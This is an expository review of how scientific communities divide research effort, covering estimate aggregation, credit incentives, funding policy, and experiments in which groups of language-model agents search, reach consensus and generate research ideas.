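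Almaatouq and colleagues argue that the effect of centralisation depends on how people's initial estimates are distributed. They reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people answered 54 numerical questions. Decentralised groups did better when the initial estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle, but centralised groups did better when a few people had made extremely high guesses, as happened on most of the questions.

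Suppose five people estimate a quantity at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 1,000, and the truth is 100. The average is 276, because the estimate of 1,000 dominates it. Now suppose one person, chosen at random, gets half of the total weight, and the ordinary average gets the other half. Four times out of five, that person's estimate is close to the truth, and the result falls to between 178 and 193. But if the person chosen is the one who said 1,000, the result rises to 638.

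Whether this is an improvement depends on how we measure it. Almaatouq and colleagues asked how often the centralised estimate is closer to the truth, and in this example it is closer 80 per cent of the time. But the average size of the error is 176 under both methods, and the average squared error is about twice as large under the centralised one. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure can matter a great deal. A group worried about wild guesses could take the median, which is exactly 100 here and gives nobody extra influence.

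Lorenz and Rauhut's results are therefore compatible with those of Becker and colleagues. Exchanging estimates tends to reduce their spread, but it makes the average more accurate only if the people who revise their estimates most were moving the average away from the truth. These experiments used quantities that people can estimate in a few moments. Scientists discussing a disputed result can also give reasons for their views, which may make their collective judgement more or less accurate.

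### When agreement is weak evidence

Outsiders often rely on scientific consensus because they can't judge the evidence themselves. How much a consensus should persuade them depends on how many of the judgements behind it are independent. Suppose an outsider starts with a credence of 0.5, and nine researchers, each right 70 per cent of the time, all say that a theory is true:

| How the nine reached their view | Independent judgements | Outsider's credence should be |
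|---|---|---|
| All nine judged for themselves | 9 | 0.9995 |
| Three judged for themselves and the rest copied them | 3 | 0.93 |
| One judged for herself and the rest copied her | 1 | 0.70 |

Copying makes the agreement look like much more evidence than it is, but the theory is no less likely to be true than it was after the original judgement.

People can reach such agreement even when each of them reasons well. Zollman gives an example of an information cascade in which a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, but the three people before her have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, so his draw and hers together contain either three of each colour or four red and two blue. The second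 announcement adds only a little evidence for red, because that person could have drawn two blue marbles and followed the first. The third adds almost none. The fourth person therefore says "red", and so does everyone after her.

If people announce their judgements in turn and follow those before them, a hundred people could agree on little more than the evidence of the first one or two. In laboratory versions of this situation, groups also fail to make full use of their members' information. Some participants help those after them by announcing what their own evidence suggests instead of following the others. But participants give too much weight to late announcements, which contain hardly any new information.

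Discussion can have a similar effect. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that when members of a biased group see each other's estimates, they tend to move towards the more common values. The group then appears to agree, but on a value that may be far from the truth. A panel can prevent members from copying one another by collecting everyone's estimate before the discussion starts, but their judgements will still not be independent if they have all relied on the same flawed study.

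## Incentives and policies that keep research varied

A panel whose members have all relied on the same flawed study can correct its mistake only if somebody else has done different work. Whether anybody does such work depends partly on what researchers stand to gain. The agents in most bandit models test the theory they think best, but real scientists also want jobs, grants and recognition. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens argued that competition for recognition can spread a community across rival projects, even when everyone agrees which project is the most promising.

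### Competing for a prize

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and all of them think the X-ray method is more likely to work. If they all choose it for that reason, the community fails when only model-building could have succeeded. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and some of them build models because they would have fewer rivals.

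Suppose ten scientists can choose between two programmes, only one of which is right. With n scientists working on it, the first programme succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 1) and the second with probability 0.4n/(n + 1), so each extra scientist helps less than the one before. The two can't both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of their probabilities. If a programme succeeds, its scientists share the prize equally.

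| Workers on first and second programme | Community's chance of success | Expected share of the prize for each worker on the first | Expected share for each worker on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.545 | 0.055 | None there |
| 8 and 2 | 0.800 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.825 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.834 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.833 | 0.100 | 0.067 |

When all ten scientists work on the first programme, each can expect 0.055 of the prize, but anyone who left to work alone on the second could expect 0.2. Scientists keep leaving until six remain. Nobody gains by moving then, because switching would give a member of the first programme an expected share of only 0.067 and a member of the second 0.075. This six-four split also gives the community its best chance of success.

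The match is not always exact. A scientist who wants the prize considers her share of a programme's success, whereas the community benefits from what one more worker would add. With 100 scientists and the same formulas, competition leads to a 60–40 split, although 55–45 would be slightly better. The chance of success differs by less than a thousandth, because both programmes already have almost all the workers they can use.

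Competition can fail badly when a method needs many people before it becomes productive. Suppose all 100 scientists use a method with a 0.6 chance of success, and a rival method needs 20 workers to reach its full chance of 0.3. Under a formula Kitcher gives for such methods, a scientist working alone on the rival has about a 0.2 per cent chance of success, but she can expect 0.6 per cent of the prize if she stays with the first method. So nobody leaves, even though moving 20 people would raise the community's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9.

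Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team. Five people who switched together would have a 4.7 per cent chance of success, so each could expect 0.9 per cent of the prize, and others would then gain by joining them. Kitcher also concluded that large communities are more likely to get stuck on the popular method. That conclusion depends on his formula, in which the number of workers a method needs grows with the size of the community. If the rival method needed 20 workers in a field of any size, scientists in a large community would switch more easily. With 400 scientists on the popular method, each could expect only 0.15 per cent of the prize, so even one scientist acting alone would gain by switching.

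Kitcher thought that a community should sometimes unite behind one theory instead of dividing its work. In his model of choosing between two theories, the best outcome is everyone working on the true theory and the worst is everyone working on the false one. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10 and −10. If the community instead gives both theories enough workers, it gains 6 when the true theory overcomes its problems, which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise. Dividing the work is then worth 3 on average. Uniting behind one theory is worth 0.2 on average if that theory has a 0.51 probability of being true, and 8 if the probability is 0.9.

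Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied this approach to the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery of the same thing is usually worth little to society, which is a reason to give the later team no credit, even if that seems harsh. Suppose two programmes have independent chances of success of 0.8 and 0.5. The weaker programme raises the chance of a discovery by only 0.1, because it makes a difference only when the stronger one fails. If every success earned a prize, the weaker programme's members could expect half a prize. Under the priority rule, they could expect 0.3 of a prize if both programmes were equally fast. In this example, the rule still attracts too many people to the weaker programme, but fewer than a prize for every success would.

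### When scientists can't see the whole field

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, scientists know how many people are working on each project and how much another worker would help. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens without that knowledge. They placed 500 agents at random on a grid of 35 by 35 units, where the distance between two agents represented how hard it was for them to communicate. The agents chose between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success. One project needed more workers than the other to reach that maximum. Each agent's expected reward was proportional to how much she raised her project's chance of success.

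When the agents could see everyone's choices, most of them worked on the harder project, which was the better division for a community of that size. When their view was limited to 12 units or less, most moved to the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one.

Agents with limited vision behave as if they belonged to a smaller community. Estimating by area, an agent who can see 7 units sees about 60 of the 499 others, and one who can see 12 units sees about 185. In a community of 60, everyone probably should work on the easier project, because there are too few people to make progress on the harder one. The agents reason correctly about the colleagues they can see, but they all underestimate how many others there are. Muldoon and Weisberg report that scientists also divide their work badly when they don't know how much each project would benefit from more workers.

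Credit may also go to the wrong person. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Few physicists noticed, and John Bell later received the credit for finding the same flaw in 1964. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, use this case to argue that credit is awarded by individual scientists rather than by the community as a single body. Each scientist credits whoever they first hear about, and the reputation goes to the person most of them have heard of.

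In Rubin and Schneider's simulation, two members of a network of 100 scientists make the same discovery at the same time. One by one, the others credit the discoverer they hear about from their closest contact who already has an opinion. A discoverer wins if at least two-thirds of the community credits her. Newcomers prefer to form links with people who already have many, so members who joined earlier are better connected and win more often. Rubin and Schneider then added a social group that had entered the field later. Members of the established group won 42.3 per cent of contests against members of the newer group and lost 16.7 per cent, with the rest tied, although the two groups were equally good at making discoveries.

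This advantage soon disappeared if the newer group grew to half the field. But it could last indefinitely if the newer group made up only 10 per cent of the field and scientists strongly preferred contacts from their own group.

Rubin and Schneider also let scientists choose between two research programmes, starting from the best division of 70 to 30. New scientists considered each programme's chance of success and how often people from their own social group had recently won credit in it. The community quickly moved away from the best division, however strongly scientists preferred their own group. Part of this shift may have occurred because the scientists judged only by the latest round of contests, whose results depend partly on luck. Comparing them with scientists who judged by a longer record would show how large that part is.

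Competition for credit can also affect how carefully scientists work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2021 simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan in which the priority rule led scientists to use smaller samples and produce less reliable findings. In Rosenstock and colleagues' bandit simulations, communities were most likely to abandon the better theory when samples were small. The priority rule could therefore spread scientists across more theories but also make each theory easier to reject by mistake.

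### Where new theories come from

Kitcher and Strevens assumed that the rival projects already existed. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that somebody has to create new theories, which leaves less time to develop old ones. It also cites the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, who warn that if a theory becomes more attractive as more people work on it, a community can become locked into an inferior theory even when its members respond to evidence.

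In the paper's own model, contributing to a theory is more valuable when more people are working on it, but less valuable as contributions accumulate. The value is (A + 1)^α/(P + 1), where A is the number of people now working on the theory, P is the number of contributions already made to it, and α sets how much it helps to have colleagues. A new theory always has a value of 1, and the probability that a scientist chooses a theory is proportional to its value.

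Suppose α is 2, and a field's only theory has nine supporters and 19 past contributions. Its value is 100/20, or 5, so a scientist has a one in six chance of starting a new theory. After ten more rounds with the same nine supporters, the theory has 109 contributions and its value has fallen to 0.91, which raises the chance of starting a new theory to slightly above a half. In the full simulation, this produces a repeating cycle in which scientists gather around a theory, use up its easier problems and move on.

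The cycle depends on scientists gaining from novelty. Someone who starts a theory in this model receives a guaranteed value of 1, even if the theory turns out to be wrong. In real science, a person who tries an unpopular idea may get nothing for it, while her colleagues learn from her failure.

### Leaving the tests to others

Economists describe shared experimental results as a public good, because everyone can use them whether or not they helped to produce them. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) showed that when several people face the same bandit problem and can see each other's results, a free-rider problem arises because each has a reason to let the others test the uncertain option. It also found an opposing effect, in which a person may experiment more now if her results will encourage others to experiment sooner, since she will then learn from their results too.

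*Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) uses simulations to study the problem in science. The simulated scientists occasionally test the theory they think is worse. This helps the community, as it did in Justin and colleagues' simulations, but scientists who decide for themselves test that theory too rarely.

Suppose, for example, that a scientist who tests the less favoured theory loses 5 units of work, and the result is worth 2 units to each of ten scientists, including her. The community gains 20 units in total, or 15 after subtracting the lost work, but she has a net loss of 3. If everyone reasons in the same way, nobody runs the test. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that actively encouraging risky and unpopular research would sometimes improve science, so we cannot assume that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone.

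Some evidence suggests that people leave experiments to others. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) gave participants a bandit problem to face together, with the same underlying facts for everyone, and found behaviour consistent with strategic free-riding. But they also observed "lonely pioneers" and frequent changes of mind that the best equilibrium in theory did not predict. The experiment supports the basic mechanism but does not justify an exact prediction of how much exploration a research community will lack.

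Kitcher's argument and Kummerfeld and Zollman's are compatible because they concern different rewards. In Kitcher's model, a scientist who leaves a crowded programme can win a prize that she shares with few others. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulations, a test mainly produces information, which everybody receives. Credit can correct free-riding if colleagues also reward well-run tests that turn out badly, but the priority rule gives them no reason to, because it rewards only discoveries.

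### What a funder could do

Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of work depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on individual competition. Wu and O'Connor review the mechanisms that preserve diversity in the models and ask which of them anyone could or should use in practice.

They start from the premise that diversity has costs. Delay and lasting splits do harm, and companies can also exploit disagreement. The tobacco industry, for example, funded research on asbestos to raise doubts about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

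Decision theory offers a standard for limiting these costs. A person facing a bandit problem does well by mostly using the option that looks best and occasionally testing the others, perhaps less often as time goes on. A community could follow the same policy by agreement, with a few laboratories always working on the less promising theories. Wu and O'Connor found that none of the usual mechanisms matches this standard exactly, and they advise against deliberately using several of them:

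| Mechanism | Main objections |
|---|---|
| Less communication between scientists | Hard to arrange, delays learning, and does little good when a problem is easy |
| Ignoring the work of marginalised colleagues | Unjust, and can leave the dominant group permanently mistaken |
| Stubbornness and confirmation bias | Hard to adjust in people, may split a field, and can damage public trust |
| Secrecy in industrial research | Companies learn from public research while withholding their own results |

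Wu and O'Connor make an exception for temporary isolation. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams image a black hole separately, with different methods, before comparing results. This prevented one team's mistake from spreading to the others and made their agreement stronger evidence. However, the teams were all investigating the same object, so their isolation did not protect a neglected theory the way Zollman's sparse networks do.

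The proposal closest to the standard is for funders to coordinate research. They could give most of their money to the leading approaches and the rest to others, increasing the share for others where accuracy matters more than speed. Where changing direction requires expensive equipment or long retraining, long-term grants could keep a few laboratories working on unpopular theories. Wu and O'Connor think scientists who take on this work may deserve extra compensation because they are less likely to make a discovery. In medicine, a funder could support doctors who honestly disagree about which treatment is better, but it should not pay for tests of a treatment that almost everyone believes is worse.

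This plan relies on institutions that may themselves be too cautious. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, reports that funding agencies, AI and scientists all tend to favour established lines of research. In one of his examples, a prospective adviser in 2003 planned ten years of Brandon Ogbunu's career, in which Ogbunu would study one family of viruses, choose a related family and then apply for a grant. Even funders willing to take risks may not know which neglected ideas deserve support, since experts often disagree. Wu and O'Connor therefore suggest lotteries. Reviewers would reject the weakest proposals, perhaps accept the very best, and choose among the rest at random, possibly with better odds for the approaches they prefer.

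Public funders also control only part of research. Wu and O'Connor cite figures showing that businesses pay for 72 per cent of research and development in the United States and carry out 75 per cent of it. Their second proposal is to require companies to share their findings. Immediate sharing might discourage companies from doing the research, so the requirement could take effect after a delay, or patents could protect companies once they have published.

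Their third proposal is to promote the work of marginalised scholars and make research communities more demographically diverse. Wu's simulations support this. The community as a whole was right more often when everyone listened, even though the dominant group's refusal to listen had kept more theories under test. The same applies to companies that have to share their results. Both proposals spread useful information, but a community that adopted them might need funders to restore some of the lost variety.

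How much variety a funder should pay for depends on the problem. In a bandit problem, a community can stop testing a treatment once it has good evidence that the treatment is worse. But Wu and O'Connor point out that a drug that is inferior on its own might work extremely well in combination with another therapy. Then, as on a rugged landscape, it can be worth studying an option that everyone correctly regards as second best. Funders at the frontier of a field seldom know in advance which kind of problem they face.

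### Comparing the models with real laboratories

Most of these models make little use of data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulations of science in sociology, beginning with one by Nigel Gilbert in 1997, tried to reproduce known patterns such as the growth in publications and the distribution of citations among papers. The models in philosophy came from a more abstract tradition. Pesonen describes models of scientific inquiry as theoretical and rarely connected with actual data, and warns that theory and models can reinforce each other. In *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja argue that showing how something could happen adds little, but that the models could provide evidence about real science if they passed suitable tests of robustness.

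*Exploit or Explore* (Zhuo, 2022), an economics paper, provides an unusually detailed comparison with real decisions. It examines large structural biology laboratories in a 1.3 billion dollar programme that the US National Institutes of Health funded from 2000 to 2015. Each project was an attempt to find the three-dimensional structure of one protein. The data cover 335,553 projects and 961,260 experimental trials, and record when each trial took place and whether it led to a published structure. About 98 per cent of the trials failed. The laboratories tried 71 per cent of the proteins only once, as one would expect if they were sampling widely to learn which were promising.

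Zhuo fitted a bandit-type rule to the choices of the four largest laboratories. The rule scores each project by its expected output plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a laboratory learns more about the project. The rule gave an average probability of 70 to 84 per cent to trials that the laboratories ran and less than 0.5 per cent to trials that they did not. When Zhuo used it to simulate the whole programme, total output came within 10 per cent of the real figure for every laboratory. When she removed the bonus, so that the simulated laboratories pursued only the projects that looked best at the time, they published 51 per cent fewer structures and received 57 per cent fewer citations.

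This is good evidence that exploration can be very valuable in real research, and that scientists sometimes explore a great deal without being stubborn or badly informed. But the 51 per cent figure comes from a simulation, since nobody ran the programme without exploration. The setting was also unusually close to a bandit problem, because the laboratories had clearly separate projects, counted their successes in the same way and used machine learning to predict which trials would work.

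Zhuo's study also provides little evidence about the incentives in dispute. Zhuo treats each laboratory as a single decision-maker, so the study does not test whether differences between scientists help. The laboratories could see one another's data and faced little competition for funding, and the funder helped choose their projects. These conditions removed much of the rivalry that Kitcher relied on, and may have weakened the temptation to free-ride that concerned Kummerfeld and Zollman. If anything, the programme resembles the coordinated funding that Wu and O'Connor recommend, but we can't tell how much the coordination contributed without comparing it to a similar programme under different rules.

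Funding lotteries could provide part of that comparison. When chance decides between proposals of similar quality, researchers can later compare what the winners and losers achieved, which would measure how much the grants helped their recipients. To find out whether a more varied field makes better progress, funders would have to use different rules in different fields and follow whole communities for years.

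## Groups of AI agents that search together

Studying research communities under different rules would be slow and expensive. Groups of AI agents are easier to study, because an experimenter can run the same search hundreds of times and change only the network or the instructions. In most such experiments, each agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Each agent reads a description of the task and the results so far, then replies with its next move.

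Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that the lessons from human communities also apply to groups of AI agents. They expect major discoveries to come from teams of agents that reason differently, rather than from one superintelligent model. Such a team should explore more possible solutions than any single agent and keep several hypotheses under consideration long enough to test them. It can also include both cautious members who follow the evidence closely and bold ones who pursue unlikely ideas.

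They think these mechanisms do not depend on specifically human features, since hard problems contain misleading partial solutions that can trap any searcher. They add that AI teams avoid some of the drawbacks of diversity, because differences in training cause no personal friction and a computer can pursue several approaches at once.

Some of their support is weaker than they suggest. They treat Hong and Page's theorem as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts, and they rely on the usual story about ulcers, which Radomski and colleagues have questioned. Their basic point doesn't depend on either. An agent that gets stuck will benefit from a colleague that gets stuck somewhere else, whether the two are people or programs. But do AI agents get stuck in different places?

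### Where differences between agents could come from

Singer and Garzino Demo describe three sources of difference:

- **Random sampling.** A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one partly by chance, so two copies can answer the same question differently. A setting called temperature makes unlikely words more common.
- **Perspective.** A designer can tell one copy to reason like an economist and another to reason like a political theorist.
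- **The underlying model.** Agents can run on models with different training data or a different internal design.

They expect the third source to produce the deepest differences. They consider it insufficient to ask one model to criticise its own answer, because the criticism draws on the same training as the answer. If that training included too little about a chemical reaction, the model will probably make a mistake and then fail to detect it.

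Most agent-based models of human communities give agents different starting points at random. Copies of one language model may lack even this variety, because they share the same learned tendencies and may respond to the same prompt in the same way. Their errors are then likely to be correlated, and adding more copies will do little to correct them.

Prompting AI agents to take different perspectives helps only to a limited extent. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives*, report that language models playing different characters often give a narrower range of responses than real populations do. Incentives are also a problem. The scientists in Kitcher's model spread out because they wanted credit, but AI agents have no careers, so a designer would have to reward them for working on something different.

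Some patterns seem to transfer to groups of language models. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews studies in which such groups did best in moderately sparse networks, and giving agents different values improved performance until the differences became extreme.

### Sixteen copies on Mason and Watts's networks

He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's search game on a map of 101 by 101 points, with language models in place of the sixteen people. Each agent was a separate copy of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The researchers built 60 landscapes of varying difficulty, each with a single highest point worth 100, and ran every landscape on all eight networks, for a total of 480 games.

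The agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of their 7,680 first moves. The prompt included the fact that they were part of a network but did not specify where to begin. In a second set of 480 games, He and colleagues added one sentence asking the agents to choose their first point at random. This raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.44 points, whereas the best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points.

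A rough calculation shows why the first move matters so much. On the hardest landscapes, about 5 per cent of points were worth 80 or more. If sixteen agents each choose a point independently at random, the chance that at least one finds such a point is about 56 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if they all choose the same point, which is no better than one agent alone.

He and colleagues also tested agents that used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that estimates the payoff of every untried point and how uncertain each estimate is. These agents began at random points and saw the same information as the language models. The table compares all the groups, and its ranges cover different levels of difficulty or versions of the method. A choice counted as copying if it was within three units of a point that a neighbour had chosen in the previous round.

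| Agents | Games in which someone found a point worth at least 99 | Choices that were copies | Correlation between an agent's copying and its payoff | Average distance between agents in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, usual start | 25–54% | 77% | 0.25 | 2–3 units |
| Language models, random start | 62–76% | 86% | 0.42 | 2–3 units |
| Bayesian agents | 91–99% | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 2–3 units |
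| People | Different landscapes | 54% | 0.69 | 10 units |

The language models copied more than people did, but their copying was less closely related to how much they earned. He and colleagues suggest that the models followed their neighbours' positions without taking enough account of the payoffs. The measure may overstate copying among agents that all began at the centre, since an agent that took a small step from there would land close to its neighbours' previous choice even if it wasn't copying them.

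The language models ended up much closer together than people did, but this loss of variety does not by itself explain their results. The Bayesian agents ended up just as close together, and they found the best point in the landscape in almost every game. Gathering in one place does no harm once one of the agents has found the best point, but the language models often gathered before any of them had found it.

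With random starts, the language models did better in networks with a shorter average distance between agents, as people had. Each extra step in that distance lowered the mean payoff by about 1.4 points. When everyone began at the centre, the network had no clear effect, partly because neighbours had little to tell each other in the early rounds. Slower networks gave no advantage on the harder landscapes, so the experiment does not support Lazer and Friedman's prediction. However, it lasted only 15 rounds, so it shares the original's main weakness as a test of that prediction.

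He and colleagues used only one language model, gpt-oss-120b, and one basic prompt, so newer models might not share the central start. Another experiment also found that language models explored little. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) used a bandit problem in which an agent had to hand a task to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds, without knowing which peer was better. The language models usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, like the doctor who gives up a treatment after a few unlucky patients. In many runs they settled on the worse peer. A standard rule that gives a bonus to uncertain options mostly chose the better peer while still occasionally trying the other.

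### Agreeing on a label

Several experiments in 2026 examined how groups of language models reach agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, reused Mason and Watts's eight networks with sixteen copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each round, two connected agents each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could remember their last two, five or ten interactions.

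Four of the networks had short paths. The other four had longer paths and, in most cases, more clustering, meaning an agent's neighbours were often connected to each other. Pairs matched most often when paths and memories were both short. In the short-path networks, 99.6 per cent of pairs matched near the end of the game when agents remembered two interactions, and 85.2 per cent when they remembered ten. Agents with longer memories still took old and conflicting choices into account, which made it harder for them to adopt the letter that was spreading.

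A longer memory made the clustered networks settle faster and the short-path networks settle more slowly. When memory increased from two to ten, the settling time fell from 926 rounds to about 190 in the clustered networks and rose from 419 to 615 in the short-path ones. "Settled" means only that the number of letters in use had stopped changing. Clustered networks usually kept more letters, because each neighbourhood had agreed on its own letter.

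Most neighbours in a group can agree with each other even when the group has no common convention. For example, a network of sixteen agents with three neighbours each has 24 links. If it consists of two halves joined by only two links, and each half uses a different letter, 22 of the 24 linked pairs will still match, a success rate of 92 per cent.

Agents choosing a letter succeed by agreeing, because any letter will do as long as everybody uses it, and an agent that holds out only lowers the score. Scientists trying to find out which theory is true, however, can all agree and still be wrong, and a split between two theories may be valuable because it keeps both under investigation. The short memories that helped Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents to agree would be a handicap in a bandit problem, where an agent that forgets old results can more easily abandon the better option after a few bad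 results.

### A comparison with human groups

Agreement is harder when agents want different outcomes. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, adapted a game that other researchers had run with human players. Thirty-six agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. In most games, half preferred red and half preferred blue. An agent received 20 pence if everyone agreed on its preferred colour, 15 pence if they agreed on the other, and nothing if they failed to agree.

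Six older open models, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral Large families, reached agreement in only 7.6 per cent of 2,160 games. Comparable human groups succeeded in 18 to 95 per cent, depending on the conditions. Two of the open models did as well as people when agents could send messages to the whole network, so limited communication was one cause of the failures.

A newer model, ChatGPT 5.6-sol, agreed in 129 of 180 games (72 per cent). Its agents gave up their preferred colour more readily when most of their neighbours had chosen the other one, and they told each other what was happening elsewhere in the network. Its results still depended heavily on the network:

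| Network | Agreement without messages | Agreement with messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few highly connected agents | 28 of 30 games | 30 of 30 |
| Local groups with some long-distance links | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Nine tight groups of four | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

In the last network, an agent could see a majority for red around it while most of the other groups had chosen blue. Agents that followed their local majority then kept the whole network divided. This would also be risky in a search for the truth, since agents that quickly join a majority may all abandon a good minority theory. The colour game can't show how often that would happen, because neither colour is correct.

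### When the network hardly matters

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about networks. The experiments used eight small AI models, with between half a billion and nine billion parameters, and a set of factual claims. Dhayalkar gave each model a starting credence in a claim and a message stating a peer's credence, then measured the model's new credence. Some claims were true, some were popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, and some had no settled answer.

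In Hegselmann and Krause's model, an agent that hears one other opinion moves to a point between that opinion and its own. The language models' new credences often fell outside the range between the two opinions, in 22 to 68 per cent of cases depending on the language model. When the two opinions were far apart, 5 to 24 per cent of the changes were away from the peer's opinion.

Each model also had its own tendency to drift towards belief or disbelief. Even if each round raises the average credence by only 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 will reach 0.9 after 30 rounds, regardless of who talks to whom. Dhayalkar ran groups of twelve agents on four kinds of network and found that changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

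Dhayalkar then simulated groups of 10,000 agents, using rules fitted to the measured responses instead of the models themselves. Network connectivity explained none of the variation in the groups' average credence. Groups based on four of the eight models, including one with seven billion parameters, usually ended up believing the false claims. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the average final credence across the claims tested was 0.76 when messages were worded neutrally and 0.48 when they were worded assertively.

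The difference between Dhayalkar's results and those of Jones and colleagues probably comes from the tasks. Nothing in the colour game favours red or blue, so an agent's neighbours strongly influence its choice. But a model already leans towards one answer on whether goldfish forget quickly. Copies of that model all lean the same way, and no network can correct an error that all its agents share. Dhayalkar did not test groups that combined different models, where opposite tendencies might partly cancel out.

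Dhayalkar's title is therefore too broad. The agents exchanged opinions but never collected new evidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether sparse networks can protect a neglected theory from a run of bad results. It also left out large models, and Dhayalkar warns that the findings may not extend to them.

### How varied are the ideas of AI research agents?

Companies and universities now use language models to propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. People usually judge the results one idea at a time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that every idea can score well for novelty while the collection becomes less varied. People can detect this only by comparing the ideas with each other.

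In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) studied 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas. They combined five ways of organising the work with five language models, the most capable of which was GPT-5.4. Each idea started from five published papers. They converted the ideas and a matching set of human papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured the average distance between pairs.

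The AI ideas were 7.5 per cent closer together than the human papers (a distance of 0.554 against 0.599), even though the prompts asked for novelty. They were more concentrated in all twelve broad fields except mathematics. GPT-5.4 showed the largest gap of the five models. Ideas from different models were slightly further apart, at 0.570, but still closer together than the human papers. Part of the gap may come from the method, since building each idea on five papers at once could pull it towards the middle of a field.

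In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that using models from different companies also added little variety. They asked twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI to suggest hypotheses that would extend published papers, then estimated the number of distinct ideas by counting near-duplicates as less than one full idea. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, compared with 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten different models. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

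These results are a problem for Singer and Garzino Demo's hope that different underlying models will provide deep differences. They are not decisive, because models that propose similar hypotheses could still make different mistakes when testing them. The twelve models may also have shared much of their training text, and Singer and Garzino Demo have more radical differences in mind, such as combining language models with systems that reason by formal logic.

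Agents also use similar methods. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, one task was to teach a model new skills without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, the agents gave their methods different names, but every method added a small set of new parameters and penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier skills.

### Does more variety lead to better research?

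Agents with more varied ideas often do better, but the comparison can mislead. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) tested four models on finding signals that predict investment returns. Across 28 runs, final scores tended to be higher when the ideas within a round were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and score was −0.43). By the sixth round, gpt-6.1-sol was still proposing about 15 hypotheses, while deepseek-v4.1-flash was down to six, mostly small adjustments.

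The two GPT models had more varied ideas and larger collections of useful signals, so their general ability could explain some of the correlation. The task also accepted a new signal only if it was not too similar to the others, which directly rewarded variety. *FML-bench* (2025) compared research agents that used the same language model, and those that explored more varied approaches still tended to do better. When the language model changed but the agent's design did not, variety was no longer decisive.

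The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied how much agents explored. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) first ran eight copies of the same agent, all using the same model, on one optimisation task. The runs' best scores ranged from 68 to 100. Each run tended to keep refining one kind of solution, even when other runs had found better ones, so the runs got stuck on different local peaks.

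Cai and colleagues then interrupted long runs at one third and two thirds of their budget. Each time, four fresh copies of the agent received all the files produced so far but none of the earlier conversation. The copies worked separately, and then only the one with the best score continued. The agents ran on GPT-5.6-terra for most of the 13 tasks and on GPT-5.5 for two. On a scale from 0 to 1, this method scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.47 for one uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs that shared the same total budget. It had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks.

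Both parts of the method helped on the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested them separately. Uninterrupted runs scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation without making copies raised this to 0.55, making copies that kept the conversation raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. The fresh copies are a little like the newcomers in March's organisation, who had not yet absorbed the official code. They also work separately before anyone compares their results, as people did in Bernstein, Shore and Lazer's experiment with intermittent contact.

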